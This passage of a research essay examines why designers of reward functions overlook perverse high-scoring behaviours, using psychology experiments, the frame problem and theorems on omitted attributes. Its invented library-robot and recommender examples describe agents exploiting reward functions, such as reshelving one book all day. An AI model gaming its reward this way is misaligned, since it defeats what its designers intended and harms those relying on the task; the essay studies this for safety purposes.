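Arbital raises an objection to its own first explanation. If people could only think of options they liked, no chess player would ever find an opponent's best move, which is the move they like least. One reply is that taking the opponent's point of view may be a separate mental step, which a person with warm feelings towards an AI might skip. Another is that people may be able to take that step only for familiar kinds of motive. They can easily imagine an opponent who wants to win or an enemy who hates them, but no one in human history has wanted to turn everything into small smiling faces.

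Chess players seem to have to learn this step. Michelle Cowley and Ruth Byrne reported in 2004 that chess masters readily found the replies that would defeat their own plans, while novices tended to continue with moves that suited the plan. Novices know that the opponent wants to beat them, but that does not seem to be enough for them to find these replies. Knowing that the agent maximises reward may not be enough for a designer either, at least until she has practised looking for high-scoring behaviours she would not want.

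### Acts that seem impossible at first

Psychologists have tested parts of this hypothesis directly. In *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, Phillips and Cushman (2017) asked people what someone facing an everyday problem could do. In one story, a person's car breaks down on the way to the airport. The study's 144 possibilities included ordinary actions, like taking a taxi, and physically impossible ones, like levitating. Others were immoral, like hijacking a car, or irrational, like selling the car in exchange for a lift. Half of the participants had to judge each possibility within 1.5 seconds, and the other half could take as long as they wanted. Phillips describes the method in TheScienceBreaker's *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*.

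People in a hurry called the immoral and irrational acts impossible almost 40% of the time, while people who had time to think rarely did. The time limit made little difference for ordinary acts.

Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, replicated the effect in a registered report, a study whose plan a journal reviews before the researchers collect the data. The effect varied with how immoral the act was. Setting the stories in wartime, when killing a combatant is permissible, did not change the effect as they had predicted.

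Cushman told the Harvard Gazette (2017) that people want to be practical about the world rather than perfectly accurate. Someone who would never hijack a car saves time by treating hijacking as out of the question. This habit leads to mistakes when the person has to predict an agent that doesn't rule hijacking out.

Still, participants in the experiment judged acts that someone else had named, whereas a designer has to think of them herself. The error also largely disappeared when people had time to reflect, and designers usually have much longer than 1.5 seconds. Medical Xpress' *The impossibility of immorality* (2017) reports another suggestion from Phillips and Cushman that bears on the chess objection. They think people may switch between two ways of seeing possibilities, one for their own actions and those of people close to them, and another that allows for the bad things strangers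 might do. If so, it would matter whether a designer thinks of the agent as an extension of herself or as a stranger, but no one seems to have tested which is more common.

### Habit decides what comes to mind

A second series of experiments measured what people thought of without any prompting. Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021), in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value representation*, argue that people use two kinds of value when they decide. The first is a cached value, a stored impression of how good an action has generally been. The second is a value they work out for the situation they are in. A cook may have "steak is good" in store and still realise that steak is wrong for tonight's vegetarian guest. In the model, a person brings to mind a small number K of actions and then picks one of them, with

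$$P(A_i\text{ comes to mind})\propto \hat V(A_i),\qquad P(\text{choose }A_i\mid A_i\text{ came to mind})\propto V(A_i,C)$$

where V̂ is the cached value of action Aᵢ and V is its value in the present context C.

Considering only a few options is usually efficient. Morris and colleagues simulated a choice among 1,000 actions in which evaluating an action takes 1 unit of time and performing one takes 25. In 1,025 units, an agent that evaluates every action can act only once, while one that relies only on habit can act 41 times. When values learned from past experience were an imperfect guide to the present context, agents did best by considering between 2 and 12 actions. In the experiments, people typically reported having considered two to four.

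Their first experiment asked people to imagine that they had just had dental surgery and could not eat anything moist, chewy or full of seeds. They chose something to cook for dinner, listed every food that had crossed their minds and then rated each one. The 185 people in the analysis rated 66% of these foods above the midpoint for how much they generally liked them, but only 49% above the midpoint for suitability that evening. They rated 85% of the foods they finally chose above the midpoint for suitability. So habit largely determined which foods came to mind, and people then chose sensibly from those.

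Food preferences are hard to control, so Morris and colleagues repeated the test with the names of the months. People first learned that each month had a randomly assigned value of 1 to 12 points. They then had to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet, and the researchers stressed that the points no longer mattered. Months that had been worth more still came to mind more often. The effect was modest, with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 in three studies. When people had lost points for the months instead of earning them, there was no clear effect.

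In the test most relevant to designers, people looked for something bad. Morris and colleagues asked some people which meal they would most want a host to cook, and others which they would least want. Liked foods intruded on the search for a bad meal over six times as often as disliked foods did on the search for a good one. This could simply be because people know more nice dishes than nasty ones. A version using months of the year avoided this problem and gave a similar result, but Morris and colleagues call it preliminary because only one of the two rounds of data collection gave a significant result on its own. People in both conditions were equally good at picking an answer from what had come to mind, so the intrusions apparently did little harm.

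Applied to reward design, the model makes it easy to see how a designer could miss even a very leaky function. Suppose that 20 behaviours score as well as the intended one, 5 of them acceptable and 15 perverse. If each were equally likely to come to mind, a designer who thought of three would miss every perverse one less than 2% of the time. Now suppose that each acceptable behaviour is 50 times as likely to come to mind as each perverse one. The acceptable behaviours then have 250 of the 265 shares, and the chance that all three ideas are acceptable is

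$$\left(\frac{250}{265}\right)^{3}\approx 0.84$$

If a designer thought of ten behaviours instead of three, there would still be about a 56% chance that none was perverse. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes each idea is an independent draw. The result depends heavily on the ratio, which nobody has measured for reward designers.

In the data on months, however, the very worst months came to mind somewhat more often than mediocre ones. If reward designers are similar, they may think of a robot setting fire to the library but overlook one that wastes its day on a single book.

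In *How we know what not to think*, Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) reviewed research from across the cognitive sciences and concluded that the actions people consider by default are both likely to occur and generally valuable. This fits both of Arbital's first two explanations. A perverse way of earning reward is usually both strange and unwelcome, so when a designer overlooks one, we can't tell which of the two was the reason.

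### When people look for the bad option

People can search for bad options in some circumstances. In *People's thinking plans adapt to the problem they're trying to solve*, Ongchoco, Knobe and Jara-Ettinger (2023) showed people an incomplete block puzzle and six pieces. A piece earned points according to its size if it fitted, and nothing if it did not. People had five seconds to rotate the pieces in their minds, which was enough for about three, and they mostly examined the large ones. They later took an average of 2.6 seconds to choose correctly between two large pieces and 5.2 seconds between two small ones, presumably because they had already worked out which large piece fitted.

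The researchers then told people that one of the four small pieces would not fit and that choosing it would cost 10 points. They call such a piece a snake. In one version every small piece was a snake, so people found one immediately. In another there was none, so people who looked for one kept looking. These people reported examining more of the small pieces, and a separate group took longer to choose between the large ones (2.9 seconds against 2.1), as expected if looking for the snake had used up their time. In a further experiment, the researchers found that the same person could switch from looking for good pieces to looking for bad ones.

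Ongchoco and colleagues also calculated when it makes sense to look for the best pieces and when to look for bad ones. Someone who can choose freely among all the pieces only needs to find the best one. Looking for bad pieces helps when the person will have to choose from a few pieces picked by somebody else, and several of the pieces might be bad. A reward designer has even less control, because the optimiser selects whichever behaviour scores highest. Knowing one excellent behaviour doesn't prevent the optimiser from selecting a bad one, so she should look for bad behaviours that could score highly.

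The experiment suggests that people will look if someone tells them there is a snake and roughly where, but a designer gets no such warning. The puzzle pieces also stayed on the screen, so the participants only had to decide which to examine, whereas the library designer has to think up the robot's trick from scratch.

In *Similar failures of consideration arise in human and machine planning*, Zhang, Langenkamp and colleagues (2025) had people find solutions for themselves in a grid-based game about a railway yard. Players earned points by pushing cargo onto targets and lost points when a train hit the cargo. They could also flip switches to turn the train. They practised on 60 ordinary problems and then faced two new kinds. In one, the best move was to switch the train away from valuable cargo and into low-value cargo. In the other, it was to push low-value cargo in front of the train to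 stop it before it reached the valuable cargo.

The two solutions involve the same sort of sacrifice, but players solved 94.5% of the switching problems and only 62.5% of the pushing problems. After solving one pushing problem, players were about 13% more likely to solve the next ones, which suggests they had not thought of the move before. Time pressure also hurt them most on the pushing problems. They solved 37% with a seven-second limit, compared with 60% when they had to wait seven seconds before starting.

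The trains hit only boxes, so morals were not involved. The experiment supports Arbital's second explanation, that people miss solutions which break a familiar pattern, here that pushing cargo under a train loses points. Zhang and colleagues expected the practice rounds to make players miss these solutions, but the evidence is mixed. Players without practice did about as badly on the pushing problems (16% against 17%, under time pressure). Practice helped only with switching.

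A computer planner that Zhang and colleagues built made the same mistake. A neural network trained on ordinary problems estimated which moves were promising, and the planner simulated sequences of moves starting from those estimates. It did worst on the pushing problems when it could run only a few simulations. This suggests one reason an agent may find a leak that its designer missed. Both may start with similar blind spots, but the agent can keep trying moves for far longer than a person can keep thinking of them.

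### A first idea that blocks others

A designer usually starts with one behaviour clearly in mind, because she is writing the reward to produce it. Research on fixation suggests that having one idea in mind makes it harder to think of others, even for people who are trying to.

David Jansson and Steven Smith reported the best-known experiments on designers in 1991. They gave engineering students and professional designers problems such as devising a spill-proof coffee cup, and showed half of them a flawed sample design. People who had seen the sample produced about as many designs as the others, but more of their designs shared its features. For example, people copied the sample cup's straw and mouthpiece even though the instructions ruled them out. Jansson and Smith called this design fixation. Terry Purcell and John Gero found in 1996 that mechanical engineers were prone to it and industrial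 designers much less so, perhaps because industrial designers learn to value being different.

A similar effect in problem-solving is called the Einstellung effect, after the German word for a mental set. Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet studied it in chess players in two 2008 articles. They gave players positions with two wins, a familiar one in five moves and a less familiar one in three, and asked for the shortest win. Many strong players found the familiar win and missed the shorter one. When the researchers changed the position so that the familiar win no longer worked, comparable players found the shorter one fairly easily. The familiar idea reduced players' performance to about that of players three standard deviations weaker.

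The players said they were looking for a better solution, but a camera tracking their eyes showed that they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the one they already had. A designer who has tried to think of a leak and failed may likewise be wrong to believe she searched widely. People who check an incomplete fault tree, a diagram of the ways a system can fail, tend to be similarly confident. The strongest players were less susceptible, which fits Cowley and Byrne's finding that masters are better at finding moves that defeat their own plans. Both results are about chess, and they do not show whether experience in writing rewards gives the same protection.

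Fixation differs from Yudkowsky's hypothesis in that the missed solution need not be repugnant. The chess players wanted the short win, but they missed it because they had thought of another idea first. A reward designer could also miss a clever, acceptable way of doing the task, as programmers may do when they write tests that only one solution can pass.

### Testing people who write rewards

None of the participants in these experiments wrote a reward function. They chose dinners, judged what a stranded traveller could do, moved cargo, designed cups and played chess. In most of these tasks they were looking for an action to take themselves, whereas a reward designer has to predict what something else will do. The results make it plausible that designers overlook perverse behaviours, but they provide little evidence about how often this happens or how much of the leakiness of real reward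 functions it explains.

The direct evidence is limited and mixed. OpenAI's researchers trusted the CoastRunners score, as one would expect if they had pictured only racing. But one participant in Booth's hungry-and-thirsty experiment foresaw the agent staying at the water and rewarded it for doing so anyway, which was a mistake in arithmetic rather than a failure to imagine other behaviors.

To test this properly, researchers would recruit people trained in reinforcement learning and have them write rewards for a task small enough for a computer to calculate the return of every behaviour. The researchers would then know every behaviour that scores at least as well as the intended solution, and could ask each designer to list as many as possible. Perverse behaviours are usually both strange and unwelcome, so the task should include four kinds of high-scoring behaviour to separate these two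 traits. For the library robot, they might look like this.

| | The library would welcome it | The library would not welcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Carry several books on each trip | Shelve the light books and leave the heavy ones |
| Strange | Drive backwards to avoid turning round | Pull one book out and put it back all day |

If designers' own values filter their ideas, they should miss the behaviours in the right-hand column, including the ordinary one. If they miss whatever is strange, they should also overlook driving backwards. A third possibility is that they list the intended solution and stop. An experiment could test this by asking half of the designers "What will the robot do?" and the other half "What could a robot do if it cared only about points?" If the second question were enough to produce nearly all the missing behaviours, it would mean that designers can think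 of these behaviours but don't look for them.

Some designers would also check a stranger's reward function instead of their own. If fixation is to blame, they should find more leaks, because they would not have spent an hour picturing the intended solution. At the end, all the designers would see the complete list of behaviours and say which ones earn more than the intended one. A designer who judges a missed behaviour correctly had only failed to think of it, while one who judges it incorrectly would have left the leak in place even after thinking of it.

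## Why an incomplete specification looks complete

A designer could suspect that her reward function has a leak without knowing what it is, much as people leave for the airport sure that they have forgotten something. But psychologists have found several situations in which people have no such suspicion and think a list or an explanation with large gaps is more or less complete.

### The car that would not start

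Engineers work out how a system might fail by drawing a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. Someone has to decide which branches to include. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) reports an experiment on whether people notice when branches are missing from a tree for a car that fails to start. A later review, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), gives the instructions and main results.

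The full tree had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh category, "all other problems". College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each. The 93 who saw the full tree attributed about 8 to "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees missing three of the six branches. All the students read instructions saying that the named categories probably didn't cover all possibilities, so someone whose tree had no ignition branch should have counted ignition failures under "all other problems".

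The table compares people's answers with two extremes. Suppose the missing branches have share r on the full tree and "all other problems" has share o. A person who forgot nothing would add all of r to "all other problems" and answer o + r. A person who forgot the missing branches completely would spread r over everything still on the page, in proportion to its share, and answer o/(1 − r).

| Who saw the shortened tree | Missing branches | "Other" if they forgot the branches completely | "Other" as they estimated it | "Other" if they forgot nothing |
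|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 12.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 16.7% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 9.7% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The first group of students answered almost exactly as if cars had no starter motor or ignition. They blamed the battery for 43% of failures, while students with the full tree blamed it for 26%. The second group did a little better, perhaps because a missing battery is harder to overlook.

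The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as the students, which seems a little harsh, since with the same branches missing, the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share to "all other problems" and the students only 16%. But only 16 mechanics saw this version and 13 saw the full tree, so some of the difference may be chance. Even the mechanics failed to move more than half of the missing share, although they must have repaired many faulty ignitions.

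A second study repeated these results. It also found that people who saw a shortened tree thought failures to start were less common overall, which matters more for safety than the earlier findings.

### Why the missing causes did not count

Fischhoff and his colleagues attributed their result to availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Branches shown on the page come to mind more easily than branches left out.

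Edward Hirt and John Castellan argued in 1988 that people were partly re-sorting the causes instead of forgetting them. A corroded cable between the battery and the starter motor could belong to either system. If the tree has no starting branch, someone may sensibly file the cable under the battery, whose share ought to rise as a result. A third possibility is that people trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes, as a listener trusts a cooperative speaker.

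Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations. They varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and separately observed people thinking up causes and sorting causes into categories. Availability was a widespread problem, and ambiguous categories made it worse wherever the person drawing the tree could not remove the ambiguity. Trust in the tree did not contribute to the effect.

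Craig Fox and Robert Clemen proposed a different mechanism in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005). They think people start by giving every listed category an equal share and then adjust too little towards what they believe. In their five studies, the bias was smaller when people knew more about the subject, which fits the mechanics' better showing, but leading experts in decision analysis still had it. They argue that the older explanations cannot fully account for their results. However, their own explanation cannot fully account for the car results. A shortened tree has four categories, so an equal share is 25%, and people who thought "all other problems" deserved 45% or 60% should have adjusted upwards from there, but all three groups ended below 25%. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a later replication of a related experiment, supported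 the general effect but found that it depends on context more than expected.

Professionals also make this sort of error with material from their own work. *Auditor Probability Judgments* (2003) reports that experienced auditors judged a hypothesis about a client more than twice as likely when researchers split it into four hypotheses that together meant the same thing.

Availability carries over fairly naturally to reward design. When a designer rereads her reward function, the terms she wrote remind her of the problems they address. She is worse off than the students in one way, because a reward function has no line for "all other problems" and nobody asks her for a numerical estimate of them. But she can run the agent, and she has more time than someone filling in a questionnaire. The experiment tested only causes that people could have recognised, so it provides no evidence about constraints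 the designer never knew.

A similar ambiguity does more harm in code. A student who files a corroded cable under "battery" has still counted the cable. But suppose a designer includes a penalty for collisions and feels that this covers damage to the furniture. If the code counts only impacts above a certain force, a robot can slowly push a table over without penalty, because the code defines "collision" more narrowly than the designer does in her head.

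A designer also can't rely on feeling sure that her specification is complete. In one experiment, 66 people judged which of two causes of death was more common, and they were right only 73% of the time when they put the odds of being right at 100 to 1. Slovic and colleagues also describe a study in which seven internationally known engineers estimated how high an embankment could go before the clay beneath it failed. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the seven ranges contained it. Slovic and colleagues think people are overconfident largely because they don't realise how shaky the assumptions behind their knowledge are.

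### Does writing the code expose the gaps?

Writing something down often shows people that they understand it less well than they thought. In studies published in 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood devices such as zips, cylinder locks and flush toilets. People then wrote out, step by step, how some of these devices work, and rated their understanding again. Next they answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, such as how to pick the lock, and gave another rating.

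People rated their understanding lower once they had tried to explain. Their ratings fell much less for facts, such as the capitals of countries, and hardly at all for procedures, such as how to bake biscuits, or for the plots of films, so people weren't just becoming more modest as the session went on. Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimated their understanding most for devices with many visible parts relative to hidden ones. They suggest that people mistake what they could work out with the object in front of them for knowledge they already have.

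Writing a reward function tests how well the designer understands the terms she includes. If she wants the robot to be gentle, she has to choose a force in newtons, and may discover that she has no idea what it should be. But writing the function is a poor test of whether a term is missing. An explanation of a lock has to get from the turning key to the moving bolt, so the writer notices if a step is missing. A reward function with a missing term still runs and returns a number for every state, so the designer can easily overlook the omission.

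Explaining how an agent could earn the reward more closely resembles Rozenblit and Keil's task. For the library robot that earns a point whenever it puts a book in the right position, the explanation might begin with the fact that the book must have been somewhere else before. It may have been somewhere else because a reader borrowed it or because someone took it off the shelf, and the robot can take books off shelves. Two sentences are enough to reach the leak, though they are easy to write when you already know what it is.

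A training run is a bit like the question about picking the lock, because the designer can't work out the result by rereading what she wrote. No one seems to have measured how designers' confidence in a reward function changes when they write it, or when they explain how an agent could score highly. The studies of zips and locks are about how something works, whereas a designer's main difficulty may be that she hasn't decided everything she wants.

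### The exploit that anyone could have foreseen

After an agent finds a gap, the missing term looks obvious. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias.

*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) describes the classic demonstration of hindsight bias, an experiment that Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975. Students read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which could have ended in a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. Fischhoff told each of four groups that a different ending was the true one, told a fifth group nothing, and asked everyone what probabilities they would have given the endings beforehand. Each group that was told an ending gave it a substantially higher probability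 than any other group did.

People also misremember their own forecasts. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various events were on President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, and later asked them to recall their answers. For events they believed had happened, they tended to remember higher probabilities than they had given. This makes it harder to learn why a constraint is missing by interviewing designers, because a designer who has watched the robot handle one book all day may sincerely remember having half thought of that possibility beforehand.

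Telling people about hindsight bias doesn't seem to help. In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski ran an experiment based on a real lawsuit about a city that had not hired anyone to watch a drawbridge. The drawbridge later became blocked and caused a flood. Yudkowsky reports that 24% of people who knew only what the city had known thought it should have taken precautions. Among people who also knew about the flood, 57% found the city negligent, and the figure was still 56% among those explicitly told to avoid hindsight bias. Paul Slovic and Fischhoff had more success in 1977 when they asked people to explain how a different result could have come about.

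Hindsight bias could make a designer trust the rest of her reward function too much. If the missing term seems obvious once she knows about it, she may blame a momentary lapse and see no reason to distrust how she checked the other terms. Fischhoff argued in 1982 that people who underestimate how surprising the past was hardly test the rules they use to predict the future, so they rarely change them. Yudkowsky adds that people learn lessons that are too specific, as when the US aviation authority banned box-cutters on planes after the attacks of September 11th 2001.

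His remarks on the space shuttle *Challenger* also apply. The shuttle exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal had stiffened in the cold. There had been warnings about the seals, but to prevent the accident NASA would have had to act on every warning that looked equally serious at the time. Similarly, a designer could have included the missing term beforehand only by including every other term that seemed just as worthwhile.

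### A reward patched twice

Suppose the library's designer finds the robot pulling out one book and putting it back all day. She adds a penalty of one point whenever its gripper takes a book from its correct position. The trick now earns nothing, and she retrains the robot. This time it pushes books off a shelf with its arm, which avoids the penalty, and earns points for picking them up and reshelving them.

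Her second, more careful patch keeps the penalty but gives reward for a book only if the returns desk has scanned it since it was last on the shelf. The table gives invented scores for an hour's work on a busy day.

| What the robot does | Original reward | After the first patch | After the second patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelves returned books as they come | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Pulls out one book and puts it back | 360 | 0 | −360 |
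| Pushes books off a shelf and reshelves them | 180 | 180 | 0 |
| Shelves light returned books and leaves the heavy ones | 75 | 75 | 75 |

The robot now leaves the atlases at the returns desk. This behaviour scored higher than the intended one under all three versions of the reward function, but the designer had not seen it before because training favours the highest-scoring behaviour, and others had scored higher. Seeing only one exploit in a run is therefore no evidence that it was the only one.

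The second patch is also broader than the first, which only forbids a movement. The second corrects the assumption that a reader has returned every book the robot shelves, and would have stopped both tricks on its own. Hindsight bias leads designers to favour narrower patches, because the exploit looks like the whole problem. But even the broader patch leaves the atlases where they are, because it corrects only the assumption that these two exploits exposed.

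Successful patches may also make a designer less watchful. Slovic and colleagues describe how dams and levees stop frequent small floods, which encourages people to build on the flood plain until the average yearly damage is higher than before. A robot that now rarely does anything odd might likewise get less supervision and more important work.

Hindsight bias is therefore a plausible cause of case-by-case patching, but nobody seems to have measured reward designers' confidence after each patch in a series. Even designers who expect more leaks may patch one case at a time, because the leak they have found is the only one they can describe well enough to write a term for.

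## Why no designer can list everything that should stay unchanged

After patching the library robot twice, its designer might decide to list everything the robot should leave unchanged instead of waiting for more exploits. She would start with the books, the shelves and the readers, and an hour later she would still be adding items. Researchers in artificial intelligence had a similar problem in the 1960s, when they tried to describe a telephone call in logic.

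### What an action leaves alone

In a 1969 paper, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to prove from written premises that a person can get into conversation with someone by looking up their number and dialling it. They wrote down what each action achieves, but the proof failed because the premises didn't rule out that the caller no longer had a telephone after looking up the number. They had to add a premise that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. A description of what an action changes does not settle what it leaves unchanged, and they called this general difficulty the frame problem.

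The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a smaller example with two rules. Painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving it gives it a new position. Suppose someone paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden. The rules imply that the object is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because moving it could have changed its colour. The programmer must also state that moving preserves colour and that painting preserves position. Logicians call such statements frame axioms.

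The number of statements about what stays the same grows quickly as actions and facts are added. With 10 actions and 100 facts, there are 1,000 action-fact pairs. If each action changes three facts, the programmer writes 30 statements about changes and 970 about things that stay the same. *Deriving Procedural and Warning Instructions from Device and Environment Models* puts the usual number at twice the product of actions and facts, here 2,000, because true facts have to stay true and false ones have to stay false.

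### Exceptions without end

McCarthy and Hayes noticed a related difficulty, which McCarthy later named the qualification problem. It concerns the conditions an action needs in order to work. Dialling the number of someone who is at home normally starts a conversation, but the directory may contain a mistake, the line may be down, or someone may have torn out the page. They gave seven exceptions and said they could think of as many more as they liked.

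The philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced both difficulties to a wider public in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984). He quotes McCarthy's story about the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a two-person rowing boat. Someone given the puzzle proposes walking upstream to a bridge, since nobody said there was no bridge. When told there is no bridge, he suggests a helicopter, and when he hears the official solution, he objects that the boat might leak.

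The library's designer has this trouble with the first term of her reward function. A book in the right position shows that the robot has shelved a return only if a reader had borrowed the book, the label on its spine belongs to it, and nobody has switched the signs on the shelves. She could list more conditions. The robot that handled one book all day exploited a case where one such condition failed.

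Dennett also tells a story about three robots. The first has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. It pulls out the wagon the battery is on, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that deduces all the consequences of a plan before acting. It has just finished proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls when the bomb goes off. The third robot separates relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, and it is still sitting outside the room, adding to its list of thousands of things to ignore, when its bomb explodes.

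Dennett acknowledges that he uses "frame problem" more broadly than McCarthy and Hayes did. He asks how anything can ignore nearly all of what it knows and still notice the few facts that matter. He thinks even clever people overlook "large and retrospectively obvious flaws" in their plans, and that they avoid disaster partly by checking their progress as they go.

### How logicians shortened the list

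Most actions leave most facts alone, so the natural remedy is to assume by default that nothing changes unless there is evidence that it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the common sense law of inertia. Classical logic can't express this default, because exceptions must be able to override it, and in classical logic a new premise never removes an old conclusion. Researchers therefore developed logics in which conclusions can be withdrawn, but these also gave unexpected results. In a well-known test case from 1987, someone loads a gun, waits and then fires it at a victim. A logic that simply kept the number of changes low could not rule out a story in which the gun became unloaded during the wait and the victim survived.

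Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, offered a remedy that stays within classical logic. For each fact F, the programmer collects all the ways an action can make it true, written γ⁺, and all the ways an action can make it false, written γ⁻. One statement then covers every action:

$$F\text{ holds after }a\;\Longleftrightarrow\;\gamma_F^{+}(a)\;\lor\;\bigl(F\text{ held before }a\;\land\;\neg\gamma_F^{-}(a)\bigr)$$

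For example, a lamp is on after an action if the action switched it on, or if it was already on and the action didn't switch it off. Logicians call this rule a successor-state axiom. The programmer needs one for each of the 100 facts, and *A Hierarchical Situation Calculus* points out that an axiom can become very complicated when many actions affect the same fact.

According to *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, the saving requires complete lists of causes, and the lists won't be complete if some effects are only implied by other constraints. The movement of the bomb on the wagon is one such effect. If a programmer forgot that pulling a wagon also moves whatever stands on it, the resulting axiom would wrongly imply that the bomb stays in the room. Combined actions cause similar trouble. Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning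 about Action and Change*, mention a table that two people can lift by its left and right sides. Lifting one side after the other can spill a glass of water on the table, while lifting both at once can keep it level. Reiter himself offered only "a simple solution (sometimes)" in his subtitle, but later researchers dealt with many of the harder cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the technical problem "more-or-less solved".

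### The opposite default in a reward function

Reward designers can't borrow this solution, because a reward function already has the wrong default. A theory of action treats a fact that nobody mentions as unchanged, which is usually correct, but a reward function gives that fact a weight of zero. The agent then loses no reward by changing it, even though the owner of a furnished room would care about changes to most of what is in it.

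Amodei and colleagues describe this as implicit indifference, and warn that an agent may disrupt much of its environment for a tiny advantage in the task. They add in a footnote that this "seems related" to the frame problem. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) makes the comparison more directly. Someone describing an action has to specify what stays the same as well as what changes, and someone writing a reward is likely to specify the task and forget what the agent should not do.

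Better prediction does not help. With a flawless set of successor-state axioms, the box-moving robot would correctly predict that only the straight route breaks the vase, and it would still take that route because it saves two steps. A robot with a poor model of the room might fail to find some of the destructive shortcuts.

The designer meant that getting the box across the room is worth 50 points, other things being equal, but the code includes only the 50 points. Dennett observes that a phrase like "other things being equal" is attractive because nobody has to say exactly what it covers, and anyone who could say so wouldn't need the phrase. Amodei and colleagues think designers should have formalised something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

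In one respect, rewards are easier to write than theories of action. A penalty for a broken vase applies whichever of the 10 actions broke it, so 100 facts need at most 100 terms instead of nearly 1,000. But 100 terms are enough only if each fact matters independently of the others. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example, the vase matters more if the patients hold it sacred and less if the boxes contain urgent medical equipment. If any two facts can matter in combination, there are 4,950 pairs to consider. Someone also has to list the 100 facts, which McCarthy and Hayes could take as given.

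### What happens to the things left out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove how much harm an omission can do under certain conditions. In their model, a person cares about a set of attributes of the world and wants more of each. All the attributes draw on a limited resource, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. Each attribute also has a floor below which it can't fall. The designer can include only some of the attributes in the reward. The agent then changes the world gradually, in any way the resource limit allows, until the reward is as high as it can go.

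Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every attribute the reward leaves out ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could score higher by reducing it a little and spending the freed resource on an attribute in the reward, so the process would not have settled.

They illustrate the model with a service that recommends videos or posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four numbers can total at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose, with invented starting numbers, that revenue and engagement quality begin at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, and that the agent shifts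 attention evenly from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement quality.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the designers have reason to be pleased, because reward and true value rise together. From the second row on, the reward keeps rising while the true value falls, ending lower than it started. Choosing a different pair of attributes would not have helped, since the four are interchangeable in the sum and any pair ends at a true value of 14.1. A reward that included only one attribute would end at 10, and one that included three would end at 17.3, which is better than the starting point but still short of the possible 20.

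The loss in this example is limited because nothing can fall below zero. The second theorem covers cases where the loss can be much larger. It applies when pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad, as happens when each attribute brings diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that under this condition, whichever attributes the designer mentioned, for any level of true value, optimisation ends below it if the floor for an unmentioned attribute is low enough. They also prove the converse, that this guarantee fails without the condition.

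The loss can grow quickly. Suppose the harm from each attribute doubles with every unit it loses and halves with every unit it gains, and the agent can raise one attribute by a unit by lowering another by a unit. When all four attributes are at 0, each causes a harm of 1, for a total of 4. If the agent then lowers both unmentioned attributes by 10 to raise both rewarded ones by 10, the reward rises by only 20, while the harm from each unmentioned attribute rises to 1,024 and the harm from the rewarded ones falls almost to zero.

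The model assumes that the agent gains from every further increase in what the reward measures and keeps optimising to the limit, so its relevance to real rewards depends on how well those assumptions hold. A robot that gets 50 points for delivering one box has nothing more to gain after delivering it, and it can break the vase only once. A recommender that engineers tune for more clicks year after year fits the model much better. The economists' argument about teachers and test scores, which goes back to work by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom in 1991, describes a similar pattern. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies that work to AI systems. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) counts Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among works that discuss limiting how strongly an agent optimises.

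### Penalties for side effects

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider an agent that keeps every attribute outside its reward unchanged. In the recommender example, diversity and well-being would stay at 7, which leaves no spare attention for the other two, so the true value stays at 16. If the designers then reward revenue and diversity while the agent holds the other two constant, it moves revenue and diversity to 5 and the true value rises to 18. If they next reward engagement and well-being, the true value reaches 20. Each reward includes only two attributes, but the designers have to know about all four to choose the pairs.

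An agent can't hold things constant one by one if nobody has listed them. Researchers have therefore tried to write the law of inertia into the reward itself, as a penalty on change in general:

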